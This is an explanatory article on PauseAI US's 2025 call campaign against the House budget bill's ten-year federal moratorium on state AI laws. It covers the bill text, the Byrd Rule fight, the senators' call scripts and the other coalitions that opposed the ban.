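# PauseAI US and the 2025 campaign against a federal moratorium on state AI laws

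## What the moratorium would have done, and the case for it

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill, the "One Big Beautiful Bill", with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. PauseAI US, a small group that wants companies to halt work on the most advanced AI, asked its supporters to call and email senators to oppose the clause. Much larger coalitions also fought it, for their own reasons. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to the law firm Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year AI State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025).

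The clause, generally known as the moratorium, was a case of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same matter. The Constitution allows this by making federal law supreme. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), Congress can preempt state law by implication or expressly, and the House chose to do it expressly, by writing the override into the text of the law.

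### The House text

The moratorium was in Section 43201 of the bill, which would also have given the Department of Commerce $500 million, largely to replace old computer systems with commercial AI. Subsection (c) would have barred states and their political subdivisions, for ten years from enactment, from enforcing any of their own laws or regulations "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) gives the full wording. The Coalition, which tracks state AI bills, opposed the measure.

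The moratorium's definitions were broad. An AI model was any software component that used AI technology to turn a defined set of inputs into outputs, and an AI system was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that ran even partly on AI. An "automated decision system" included software based on AI, machine learning, data analytics or just "statistical modeling", if its output, such as a score or recommendation, replaced or materially influenced a human decision. Statistical modeling long predates what most people call AI, and under that wording an insurer's pricing formula could qualify. The law firm Goodwin expected the moratorium to affect regulators in finance, insurance, education and health care (*House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, 2025).

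The House exempted laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or to streamline procedures such as permitting and procurement. An exempt law could not impose a substantive requirement on AI, such as one on design, documentation, liability or tax, unless federal law imposed the same requirement or a general law imposed it equally on comparable non-AI systems. Any fee had to be reasonable and based on cost. In *State AI Regulation Survived a Federal Ban. What Comes Next?*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Kohler (2025) interpreted these terms as sparing laws of general application, such as ordinary consumer protection laws.

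But the bill joined the conditions with "and", so on a literal reading, a consumer-protection statute that treats AI like any other product would not meet them all, because its purpose is not to clear the way for AI. A court might have held that such a statute does not "regulate" AI, but the bill never defined "regulating". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank whose analysts favored preemption, acknowledged this in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*.

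A separate exemption covered any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty, so prosecutors could still have charged people under criminal deepfake laws. But Senator Maria Cantwell (2025) argued in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that victims of sexually explicit deepfakes could have lost the right to sue under state civil laws. Cantwell, from Washington, was the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and a leading opponent of the moratorium.

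The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing AI laws, including those they had already passed. Utah, for example, has required certain businesses since May 2024 to disclose to customers that they are dealing with generative AI. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, also passed in 2024, protects a person's voice against imitation. Cantwell listed it among the laws that "could" be blocked, because it singles out AI. She pointed out that states could still have passed new laws, though few legislatures would pass one that could not be enforced for a decade.

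Colorado's 2024 act was the broadest of her examples. It would have required developers and users of "high-risk" AI to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful bias in decisions that software makes or shapes. Colorado postponed the act and, in May 2026, replaced it before it took effect with a narrower law that drops the duty of care, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026).

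Goodwin estimated that more than 1,000 pending bills were at stake. The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025) cites a lower count from the Transparency Coalition, which found that lawmakers in 45 states had considered nearly 600 bills that year. The two counts presumably differ because the trackers define an AI bill differently.

### Why the Byrd Rule stood in the way

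Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats. Budget reconciliation avoids the 60-vote requirement. Congress first adopts a budget resolution that directs particular committees to change spending or tax laws within their jurisdiction, and the committees' proposals go into a single bill. Senate debate on that bill is limited to 20 hours, so opponents cannot filibuster it and a simple majority can pass it, according to a guide by House Budget Committee Democrats.

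Reconciliation bills are subject to the Byrd Rule, which the Senate first adopted in the mid-1980s after committees had begun loading such bills with unrelated matter. Senator Robert Byrd, the rule's author, counted 122 such items in one bill. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) lists six definitions of "extraneous" matter, two of which bore on the moratorium. A provision is extraneous if it does not change federal spending, revenue, or the "terms and conditions" on which the government spends or collects money. It is also extraneous if its budgetary effects are "merely incidental" to its policy.

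Enforcement goes in steps:

1. Before the bill reaches the floor, the parliamentarian, the Senate official who advises on the rule, reviews doubtful provisions with Senate staff. Insiders call this the "Byrd bath", and it gives drafters a chance to rewrite.
2. On the floor, any senator may raise a point of order, a formal objection, against specific text.
3. The presiding officer rules on it, with the parliamentarian's advice.
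4. If the objection succeeds, the text drops out and the rest of the bill goes forward. Supporters need 60 votes to waive the rule and keep the text.

None of this binds the House, which could pass the ban by simple majority and leave the problem to the Senate. The problem was clear from the start, and Nextgov's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation* (2025) warned in May that the text might break Senate rules. Ordering states to stop enforcing their laws neither spends nor raises federal money. The same section gave the Commerce Department $500 million, but the department could have spent all of it whether or not Colorado enforced a discrimination law. Under the working test that the Congressional Research Service describes, deleting a true "term and condition" changes projected spending, and deleting subsection (c) would not have changed it.

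An earlier fight showed how drafters might get around this. In 2015 House Republicans tried to use reconciliation to repeal the individual mandate, the rule that most Americans must have health insurance or pay a penalty. Repealing it along with the matching employer mandate would have saved about $147 billion over ten years, but the parliamentarian advised that outright repeal was extraneous because the policy change far outweighed the savings. The Senate then kept the mandate and cut the penalty to zero. That passed the test because a penalty is a budgetary measure, although some argued that the two versions were the same policy in effect.

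### From the House ban to a condition on broadband money

The House Energy and Commerce Committee advanced the moratorium early on 14 May. The vote was 29 to 24, according to *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Markup reports a vote of 30 to 24 for the budget text as a whole. Two days later the House Budget Committee rejected the entire package, but leaders revived it, and the House passed it 215 to 214 on 22 May.

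The committee's version covered any law "regulating" AI. For the final version, the drafters changed this to "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating", confined it to AI in interstate commerce, and added the exemption for criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. None of these edits addressed the Byrd Rule problem.

On 5 June, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, released a version that tied the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal fund for extending internet service. The text, printed in the Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), added $500 million to BEAD and allowed states to spend program money on infrastructure for AI as well as broadband. It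 barred the government from committing funds to any state that did not comply with a ten-year moratorium. The moratorium's wording was nearly the same as the House's, but it left out the exemption for criminal penalties.

Congress often attaches conditions to federal grants. Under the moratorium, a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws would become one of those conditions. That made the promise a term or condition of spending, which fit the Byrd Rule's own language. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) judged that the House ban would probably have violated the rule and that the tie to spending made the revised version easier to clear. The approach worked at first. Over the weekend of 21 and 22 June, Senate Democrats announced that the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, had cleared the provision,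 so it would not need 60 votes, as Axios reported in *Senate parliamentarian greenlights AI moratorium* (2025).

Cruz maintained that only the new $500 million depended on the promise. Cantwell argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the text put the whole $42.45 billion at risk. It blocked funds under "this section", which she took to mean the entire BEAD statute, and it let the Commerce Department take back money from states that broke the moratorium. She gave the example of Utah, which had a $317 million allocation and an AI disclosure law of the sort the moratorium would suspend.

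Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, reached a conclusion close to Cantwell's on narrower grounds. They thought the funding bar itself applied only to new money, but that the power to take money back had no such limit. A state that accepted any share of the $500 million and later fell out of compliance, even by accident, could therefore lose its whole allocation. A state that refused the new money faced less risk, but if the department reclaimed old funds for some other reason, such as poor performance, the state could get them back only by accepting the moratorium.

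By 25 June Cruz had relabeled the measure "voluntary" and a "temporary pause", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025). That night MacDonough, the Senate parliamentarian, met Cruz and Cantwell. Cantwell told reporters afterwards that MacDonough had asked Cruz to rewrite the measure, according to The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in 'big, beautiful bill'*. MacDonough gave final clearance on 27 June, allowing the moratorium to stay if its conditions plainly applied only to the $500 million, according to Axios's *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

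On those terms, the moratorium was much weaker than the one the House had passed, because a state could turn down its share of a fund worth 1.2 percent of BEAD and go on enforcing its AI laws. It is less certain that the text kept the measure that weak. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, considered their objections still relevant to the draft of 30 June. One objection was that an AI company sued by a state might use the moratorium as a defense, which would make the measure work as a ban, at least in any state that had taken the money.

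### The case for it, and the main reply

Cruz, White House advisers and much of the technology industry wanted the moratorium. Kohler names Meta, Google and OpenAI among the developers that backed it with money and prestige. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the Republican who introduced it in the House, said it was necessary to resolve a patchwork of state rules. Adam Thierer (2025), a fellow at the R Street Institute, argued for preemption in May and made the full case in written testimony to a House subcommittee that September, after the moratorium had failed.

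Thierer warned of dozens of different definitions of terms such as "high risk" and "consequential decision". A developer usually offers the same model in every state, so it would have to satisfy all of them. Large companies can hire lawyers to do that but start-ups often cannot, so rules aimed at large companies may end up protecting those companies from competition.

The usual objection to a moratorium is that states should be free to try different policies and learn from one another. Thierer responded in his testimony that California had almost 50 AI bills pending and New York more than 130. If firms build one product to meet the strictest large state's rules, that state in effect legislates for the country, and states that prefer lighter rules never get to try them. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce to prevent this kind of spillover, and Thierer wanted Congress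 to act without waiting for courts to strike down state laws one at a time. He also attributed American dominance of the internet to a decision in the 1990s to keep regulation light and national.

Supporters also saw the United States in a race with China for AI leadership, in which conflicting state rules would slow only the American side. The day after the release of Cruz's text, the head of INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association for internet and network companies, praised it as essential to winning that race.

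Thierer cited three Democratic governors who also worried about fragmentation, including Ned Lamont of Connecticut, who feared "a patchwork quilt of regulations". Jared Polis of Colorado had signed the state's 2024 act with misgivings and a year later endorsed a federal moratorium. Colorado later replaced the act before it took effect. Supporters of the moratorium can cite this as evidence that the law was troublesome, and opponents can answer that Colorado fixed the problem without a federal ban, though Ropes & Gray list federal scrutiny among the reasons for the change.

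The main reply was that the moratorium would have suspended state rules without replacing them. In a 5 June letter published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), California Democrats in the House objected to blocking state safeguards "without any meaningful federal alternative". Scott Wiener, a California state senator whose AI safety bill the governor vetoed in 2024, made a similar argument in a post quoted by Fortune (2025). "Congress is incapable of meaningful AI regulation to protect the public," he wrote, adding that it was quite capable of doing nothing while stopping the states from acting.

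The text supports this, since neither Section 43201 nor Cruz's version contained a national standard for AI developers or a deadline for writing one. The closest precedent, as Kohler notes, is digital privacy, where states acted because Congress had not, and where disputes over preemption itself had sunk recent federal bills. That precedent weakens the argument supporters could make that the pause would give Congress time. Thierer implicitly conceded part of the case against the moratorium in his own September plan. It would have preempted state rules on frontier AI, the most advanced models, but unlike the moratorium, it would also have given federal standards bodies the job of overseeing the safety of those models.

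Supporters also argued that general laws on fraud, discrimination or product liability would still apply to AI, which assumes courts would read the exemption generously. That argument is reasonable for harms that a court can remedy afterwards, but weak for catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or escapes human control. That risk was why PauseAI US cared about the moratorium. State bills on catastrophic risk try to impose duties on developers before anything goes wrong. New York's legislature was advancing one that June, modeled on Wiener's, and the House text would have made it unenforceable until 2035.

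## What PauseAI US asked people to do and say

### A treaty group takes up state law

PauseAI US wants an international treaty that stops frontier AI development until it is safe to continue. Holly Elmore founded the group and is its executive director (Goldman, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026). She trained as an evolutionary biologist and later studied wild animal welfare at Rethink Priorities, a research organization. Felix De Simone, the organizing director, came from environmental campaigns. He lobbies Congress from Washington and runs workshops where volunteers write to and call legislators. In a fundraising appeal from late 2024, PauseAI US reported salaries of $260,000 a year for three full-time staff and warned that it had only enough money to last the year. Donors gave about $100,000 in response.

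PauseAI US is easily confused with PauseAI, an international organization that began in 2023. Elmore told donors that the two were separate legal entities, particularly because PauseAI US lobbies and has to follow American lobbying law. PauseAI's website at one time listed the American group among national organizations that ran their own campaigns. By 2026 the two groups had grown further apart. Da Rui and Fournes called PauseAI US "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach" in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. That year PauseAI's chief executive also emailed supporters to say that PauseAI "disendorses" the American group's current leadership and to condemn attacks on people's character. In the discussion under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, many commenters connected this condemnation with Elmore's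 public criticism of people who work at AI companies or defend them.

PauseAI US, Elmore's group, sent the May 2025 appeals. PauseAI has also associated itself with the fight over the moratorium. In September 2025 it wrote that "PauseAI volunteers and others" had contacted senators about the moratorium, but it did not mention PauseAI US.

State law was an odd cause for a group that wants a treaty. None of the prominent state laws at stake would have paused AI development, and in November 2024 De Simone had told prospective donors that the group's focus on international coordination set it apart from others lobbying in Washington. But the group expects most of its effect to come from shifting the Overton window, the range of policies that the public and politicians take seriously, so that milder safety measures can pass. Its donation page describes strong regulation short of a pause as "still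 a better world". A recruitment notice, *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders*, lists federal and state safeguards on frontier AI alongside the treaty as things the group advocates.

PauseAI US also worked on state AI laws. In 2024 De Simone ran workshops to help people email and call California legislators about Scott Wiener's AI safety bill. After the governor vetoed the bill, the group worked with the legal scholar Gabriel Weil on a 2026 ballot initiative that would have recast it around strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm its system causes even if the developer was careful. The House text of the moratorium covered liability rules that single out AI, so it would probably have made such an initiative unenforceable.

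### The appeals of May 2025

The House Energy and Commerce Committee advanced the moratorium early on 14 May, and PauseAI US responded within about a day. Its appeal went up on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. There Elmore and De Simone (2025), in *[urgent] Americans*, gave readers three tasks for that same day, in order of priority:

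1. Call and email both of their own senators, which would take five minutes. Readers were to say that they opposed AI preemption and ask for a point of order under the Byrd Rule.
2. Call and email members of the Senate Budget Committee, as many as they had time for. People from other states could do this too, if they introduced themselves as concerned citizens and mentioned the senator's role on the committee.
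3. Call and email the Senate's leaders with the same message. The post gave telephone numbers for John Thune, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, the minority leader, and Lindsey Graham, who chaired the Budget Committee.

Elmore and De Simone asked people to call their senators every day until the provision was gone. The group published the same appeal on social media that night.

At this point the Senate had nothing to vote on. The House Budget Committee had yet to take up the bill, and the full House would not vote for another week. Yet the first appeal did not ask people to call House members, possibly because only a senator can raise the Byrd Rule objection that the group wanted. The House then passed the bill by a single vote, though calls about AI seem unlikely to have turned a representative against an entire budget.

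The choice of the Budget Committee is also open to question, because the Senate's AI text came from the Commerce Committee under Ted Cruz. Someone who worked through the May list in order would have reached Cruz's committee only by chance. Elmore and De Simone called the Budget Committee "front & center" of the reconciliation bill, which was true of the package as a whole.

PauseAI US (2025) turned to the House on 17 May, posting instructions for submitting written comments against the moratorium to the record of the House markup, the committee session for amending and voting on the bill. A reader of the forum post, LeahC, had pointed out on 15 May that any person or organization could email a statement to the House Budget Committee until the close of business on 19 May. PauseAI US sent a last reminder about an hour before the deadline. The committee had already voted to advance the bill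 on the night of 18 May, so comments that arrived on 19 May could enter the record but could not influence that vote.

On 27 May, five days after the House passed the bill, the group told its followers to "keep calling" and reposted its original thread. The instructions in the thread were still to ask for a Byrd Rule point of order.

Supporters of the campaign did not think the ban was likely to pass, but they worried that it might. On 19 May another forum user, Will Aldred, quoted forecasters at Sentinel, a group that watches for global catastrophes, who gave a 28 percent chance that the United States would enact a ten-year ban by the end of 2025. Aldred called that "concerningly high" and urged Americans to contact their senators.

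### How the scripts changed

The 15 May script took less than a minute to read aloud. The caller gave their name and state, objected that the bill banned state AI laws without creating any federal safeguards, and said experts expected that AI might cause "mass harm within the next few years". The caller then made the procedural argument that overriding state AI laws "doesn't impact federal taxes or spending", and ended by asking the senator to speak out and raise a point of order.

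LeahC advised against the procedural part. According to LeahC, House Republicans had acknowledged the Byrd Rule problem during the committee's markup and were ready to argue that the ban was necessary to protect the same section's funding for modernizing federal computer systems. Thune had said publicly that he opposed overruling the parliamentarian, and his staff were already consulting her about the bill. LeahC wrote that daily calls about procedure "may or may not change any minds", but that objections to the substance might work even on conservatives who care about states' rights.

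A later set of templates leaves out the Byrd Rule. It is undated and unsigned, but its call script for a person's own senators repeats the May script almost word for word, apart from the procedural argument, which suggests that PauseAI US wrote both. June is the most likely date, because the emails in the set refer to the House passing the moratorium in May and to opposition from bipartisan groups of state legislators, 260 of whom signed an open letter in June, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*.

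| Call script | How callers describe themselves | Reasons they give | What they ask of the senator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May, own senators | Resident of the state | No federal safeguards; mass harm within a few years; breach of the Byrd Rule | Speak out and raise a point of order |
| Later, own senators | Resident of the state | No federal safeguards; mass harm within a few years | Speak out and fight to have the ban removed |
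| Later, "sway votes" | Concerned citizen | No federal safeguards; mass harm within a few years | Speak out and fight to have the ban removed |
| Later, Republican opponents of the ban | Name only | Weaker AI security; states unable to protect people; risk of federal inaction | Keep fighting, and urge colleagues to do the same |

LeahC's advice may have had nothing to do with the change. About an hour before LeahC commented, Elmore had told someone else in the same discussion that the group was asking people to oppose the provision "because of the content", with the Byrd Rule as an additional problem. The group was also still circulating the procedural request on 27 May. The change may instead have been a response to events in the Senate. Cruz tied the moratorium to broadband money in early June, and after that, callers who said the ban had no effect on federal spending would have been describing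 the House's text rather than the Senate's.

The Byrd Rule request had one advantage: a single senator could act on it. But the decision depended on how the parliamentarian read the rule, which constituents could not influence, and drafters could answer a procedural objection by rewriting the provision, as Cruz did. An objection to leaving AI without state or federal rules applied equally to his new version.

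PauseAI US also improved how it grouped senators. In May it had sorted them by office, but the later templates sorted them by how they might vote. Republicans who already opposed the ban got a message of thanks. The email version called the moratorium a "massive handout" to AI companies and praised the senator for "standing up to Big Tech". That language suited Republicans who distrust the technology industry, and the emails to other senators didn't use it. Undecided senators got the same arguments as everyone else, from callers who introduced themselves only as concerned citizens, and an office that tallies its own voters' opinions has little reason to count such calls.

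None of the later scripts mentioned broadband money. If a caller described the measure as a flat ten-year ban, a senator who favored Cruz's text could have replied that a state could keep its laws by refusing the money.

### The argument from catastrophic risk

On the moratorium, PauseAI US made the same demand as more cautious organizations and differed only in its reasons. It did not ask its callers to mention a pause or a treaty, although in November 2024 Elmore had described the group's lobbying as an "outside game", in which its blunter demands make those of more cautious organizations look reasonable.

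Those reasons depended on timing. If AI could cause mass harm within a few years, a ten-year ban would cover the whole period in which safeguards might matter. Only Congress could have acted during that time, and it had shown "little interest in seriously preventing AI danger", in Elmore and De Simone's words. The later emails also said that thousands of leading scientists warned of out-of-control AI, and that state laws would give Congress models for its own legislation.

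The weak point is that the laws states had already passed mostly concerned matters such as deepfakes, disclosure and discrimination, rather than that danger. The scripts gave no example of a state law that protected people from mass harm, and in May 2025 a caller would have struggled to name one. Wiener's bill had been vetoed. New York's RAISE Act, which would require the largest developers to have a safety plan, passed the legislature only in June, and on 17 June PauseAI US was asking New Yorkers to call Governor Kathy Hochul and urge her to sign it. So the argument was mainly about laws that states might pass before 2035. That is a fair reason to oppose a ten-year ban, but it is harder to explain to a senator's aide in a short call than the loss of a law already in force.

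Elmore and De Simone did not defend state power on principle, writing that stopping the states "might be okay" if Congress could be trusted to regulate AI instead. Matrice Jacobine, a commenter, asked how the ban could be legal when federalism seemed designed to prevent such laws. Elmore replied that preemption itself was not unusual. Her complaint was the lack of federal rules to replace the state ones. Another commenter, Larks, added that Congress also needs a specific constitutional power to legislate. For the moratorium, that is the power over interstate commerce, which the Supreme Court has read very broadly since *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942).

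Another commenter, David Mathers, objected to treating limits on federal power as protection for citizens. He pointed out that in the American South, the federal government often tried to protect Black citizens while state governments resisted in the name of states' rights. Elmore thought animal welfare, her former field, was a closer comparison. She wrote that preemption there usually comes from powerful lobbies, such as animal agriculture and pesticide makers, which have more influence in Washington than in the states. She thought AI companies likewise "want to have a bottleneck they control", and that state legislatures could act as a check.

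Meta, Google and OpenAI backed the moratorium, which is consistent with both Elmore's account and the supporters', since a company that only wanted one set of national rules would also prefer to deal with Congress. Companies lobby state governments too. The moratorium's text is better evidence for Elmore's suspicion, because it contained no uniform rules, and a company that wanted them would have had reason to ask for some.

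### About 500 calls

By late July 2025 PauseAI US was telling donors that it had inspired more than a thousand calls to legislators, 500 of them against preemption. It counted the calls using a Google form that people filled in afterward. The group stressed that the count included only reported calls, and some callers surely never filled in the form. The count excluded emails.

Even allowing for that, the number is small. If all 500 calls were made between the appeal of 15 May and the Senate vote on 1 July, they came to about eleven a day across the country, or five per senator in total. Probably far fewer than 500 people made them. A hundred people could have made all the calls if each called their own two senators and the three leaders on the May list once. The published total is not broken down by state, senator or date, so there is no way to tell how many calls reached undecided senators.

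Calling scripts are based on the assumption that the number of calls matters more than their eloquence. Da Rui and Fournes, explaining the reasoning for the international PauseAI, say politicians judge mass messages by their volume and the effort behind them, because a voter who bothers to write or call may remember the issue at the next election. Da Rui and Fournes draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that a movement impresses political leaders through its worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. A shared script helps with unity, but PauseAI US fell short on numbers, which it blamed on its equipment.

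PauseAI US had to talk volunteers through several steps before they reached a legislator's office, and volunteers could get lost at any step. On 28 July the group began raising $10,000 for a two-year license to Muster, a program for running advocacy campaigns. Muster would let people call from the group's website, with current details of their representatives, and would log each call automatically. It could also group all calls about successive votes on the same bill. The fundraising page shows $6,375 from nine supporters.

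The group's August newsletter carried the headline "AI Preemption Defeated! A tale of grassroots victory", according to *PauseAI US*, the newsletter's entry in the Reletter directory.

In November 2025 supporters of preemption tried to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy bill. PauseAI US responded with "power hours", online sessions held at lunchtime, Washington time, on 19, 20 and 21 November. Organizers taught people how to call Congress and told them which offices to try. They asked those who could not attend to call and email their own members of Congress, and to call key offices on the House and Senate Armed Services Committees, which handle the defense bill. The online form for contacting members appears to have run on Muster, so the group had apparently found the money for it. In the invitation, PauseAI US attributed the Senate's July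 vote to "public outcry". Republican leaders gave up on the NDAA attempt in early December, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*.

PauseAI US has since reported 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails on all its issues. The earlier count of a thousand excluded emails, so comparing the two totals doesn't show how much calling has grown since July 2025.

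## The other opponents and the arguments they used

The 500 calls that PauseAI US counted were a small part of the opposition to the moratorium. Civil rights groups, unions, parents, musicians, state officials and some very conservative Republicans also fought it, and few of them mentioned catastrophic risk.

### Civil rights, labor and consumer groups

Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, organized a letter to House leaders on 19 May, five days after the committee vote. More than 140 organizations signed it. The National Consumer Law Center's copy of the letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), lists signatories including the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the teachers' union AFT, National Nurses United, Mozilla and Amazon Employees for Climate Justice.

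The signers called the moratorium a "total immunity provision". They wrote that a company could deliberately design an algorithm that causes foreseeable harm and still be unaccountable to lawmakers and the public. This overstates the moratorium's effect, because federal law would still have applied to the company, and general state laws might have too, depending on how courts read the exemption.

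Opponents had a better argument against supporters who said that general laws would be protection enough. A state regulator who suspects that a landlord's software rejects Black tenants can use ordinary antidiscrimination law, but first has to find out how the software works. State transparency rules for AI help with that. If a moratorium stopped the state from enforcing those rules, the antidiscrimination law would stay in force but be much harder to use.

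The signers answered the claim that regulation holds back innovation by saying that safety rules for cars and factories had helped people trust and adopt new technology. Their accusation that the White House was contradicting its own memo on "high impact" AI was weaker, since that memo covers how federal agencies use AI and places no duties on private companies.

On 25 June the coalition sent senators a second letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). Most of it repeated the first, but the signers also called tying the moratorium to broadband money "budgetary blackmail" and said they would accept no version of the moratorium. Cruz was rewriting the text that week, and a coalition that objected only to particular parts would have been easier to divide.

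### Child-safety groups and artists

Common Sense Media, which reviews films, apps and games for families, led a separate coalition with Encode, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance. The coalition began with 77 groups, whose letter Common Sense Media (2025) announced on 21 May. By the end of June it had grown to more than 130 groups, including the NAACP, the Music Artists Coalition, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the socially conservative Center for Arizona Policy.

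The coalition's letter of 30 June addressed a new text, in which Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had just agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on artists' likenesses. But a law qualified for the exemption only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The signers pointed out that legislators had written many of these laws specifically to deal with algorithms and AI, so they burden AI by design. They expected Tennessee's ELVIS Act to fail the test. Companies could also tie up a law in court even where the state might win.

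They also used the supporters' complaint about a patchwork of state rules against the moratorium. With only $500 million on offer, they predicted, many states would refuse the money and keep their laws, so companies would still face different rules in different states. And they warned that temporary federal moratoria tend to become permanent. They gave no example, but one is the temporary ban on state taxes on internet access that Congress imposed in 1998, kept renewing, and made permanent in 2016.

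### AI policy groups

Some organizations in these coalitions also worried about catastrophic risk. Encode, which started as a youth group, had co-sponsored Scott Wiener's AI safety bill in California. The Future of Life Institute had published a well-known open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), led by former congressman Brad Carson, lobbies on AI more generally.

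In public, all three argued against the moratorium mostly on other grounds. In a statement that Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee collected for *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, Encode warned of deepfake pornography, fraud and scams against the elderly. Carson spoke of transparency requirements, rules for young people online and protections for artists, according to a press release from Americans for Responsible Innovation.

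The Future of Life Institute ran a video advertisement against preemption. Its head of government affairs, Jason Van Beek, told the Washington Post that the moratorium would leave AI companies with fewer rules than a Washington nail salon. In another interview, quoted in the institute's *Senate Rejects Ban on AI Regulation* (2025), he said the country would be "completely unprepared" for some foreseeable consequences of AI. This was closer to PauseAI US's argument, though still much vaguer.

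### State officials and populist Republicans

On 3 June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states wrote to Congress. They included 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers’ Request to Oppose AI Preemption*. The legislators argued that states can respond to new problems faster than Congress, and that the moratorium would halt existing laws, some of which regulate more than AI. Forty state attorneys general had already objected in May, calling the moratorium "wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts" to prevent known harms and noting that some of the laws at risk had been in force for many years.

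State officials' letters mattered to Republican senators because so many of the signers were Republicans, although the officials had an obvious interest in keeping their own powers. On 27 June, 17 Republican governors joined in, complaining that Congress was "burying" the provision in a budget bill without a proper public debate. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes the passage. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas also responded to the argument about China. She agreed that the United States had to win the AI race, but said it would not do so by sacrificing "the health, safety, and prosperity of our people".

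The National Conference of State Legislatures, which represents legislators of both parties, restated its opposition on 24 June (NCSL, 2025). Its president, Wayne Harper, was a senior member of the Utah Senate, and Utah had both an AI disclosure law and a large broadband allocation at stake.

Populist Republicans objected because they favored states' rights and distrusted technology companies. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a representative from Georgia, voted for the House bill, which passed by a single vote. In early June she said she had not known the moratorium was in it and would otherwise have voted no. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected that the moratorium would override state efforts against "Big Tech's worst abuses" and put no federal safeguards in their place. House Democrats from California had made the same complaint.

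Some of these arguments were closer to PauseAI US's than anything in the coalition letters. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter quotes a lawmaker who said that nobody can predict what AI will be in one year, "let alone 10", and who was "pro-humanity. Not pro-transhumanity". PauseAI US also objected to restricting the states for ten years while the technology changed so quickly. Adam Thierer, who had argued for preemption, was alarmed by the new movement, which he described as "hell-bent on destroying a digital technology sector" in a comment quoted in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*.

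### How large each effort was

The petitions drew far more people than the letters. Axios reported that ARI, Accountable Tech and Public Citizen had collected more than 25,000 signatures by 4 June. On 17 June, Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* (2025) gave a higher total. After the vote, Demand Progress (2025) said its campaigns had led more than 100,000 people to contact Congress.

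| Group | Tactic | Reported number | Date (2025) | Main argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand Progress and allies | Two letters | 140+ organizations | 19 May, 25 June | Companies would escape accountability for harm |
| State attorneys general | Letter | 40 | May | Consumers would lose existing rights |
| State legislators | Letter | 260 | 3 June | States act faster than Congress |
| ARI, Accountable Tech, Public Citizen | Petition | 25,000+ signatures | By 4 June | Online harms, scams, effects on workers |
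| Common Sense Media and others | Petition | 60,000+ signatures | By 17 June | Children and consumers would lose protection |
| Republican governors | Letter | 17 | 27 June | States' rights, lack of public debate |
| Common Sense Media, Encode, ARI and others | Letter | 130+ organizations | 30 June | The new exemptions would not work |
| Demand Progress | Messages to Congress | 100,000+ people | By 1 July | "Reckless AI policies" |
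| PauseAI US | Calls | 500 reported | By late July | Catastrophic risk |

Adding these numbers would count some opponents more than once. The three groups behind the 25,000 signatures also helped organize the effort that reached 60,000, so the larger total probably includes the smaller one. Many organizations signed more than one letter. The 100,000 people had written about "reckless AI policies", a wider subject than the moratorium, and some may have signed the petitions too.

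Another difference is that the figure for PauseAI US counts calls, not petition signatures. A call probably counts for more than a signature, though nobody knows how much more. An aide has to answer it or listen to a message, and can learn whether the caller is a constituent. Signing an online petition takes a minute, and a senator may hear only the total. In its *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* (2025), the Consumer Federation of America reported that its members had also called their senators, but gave no number.

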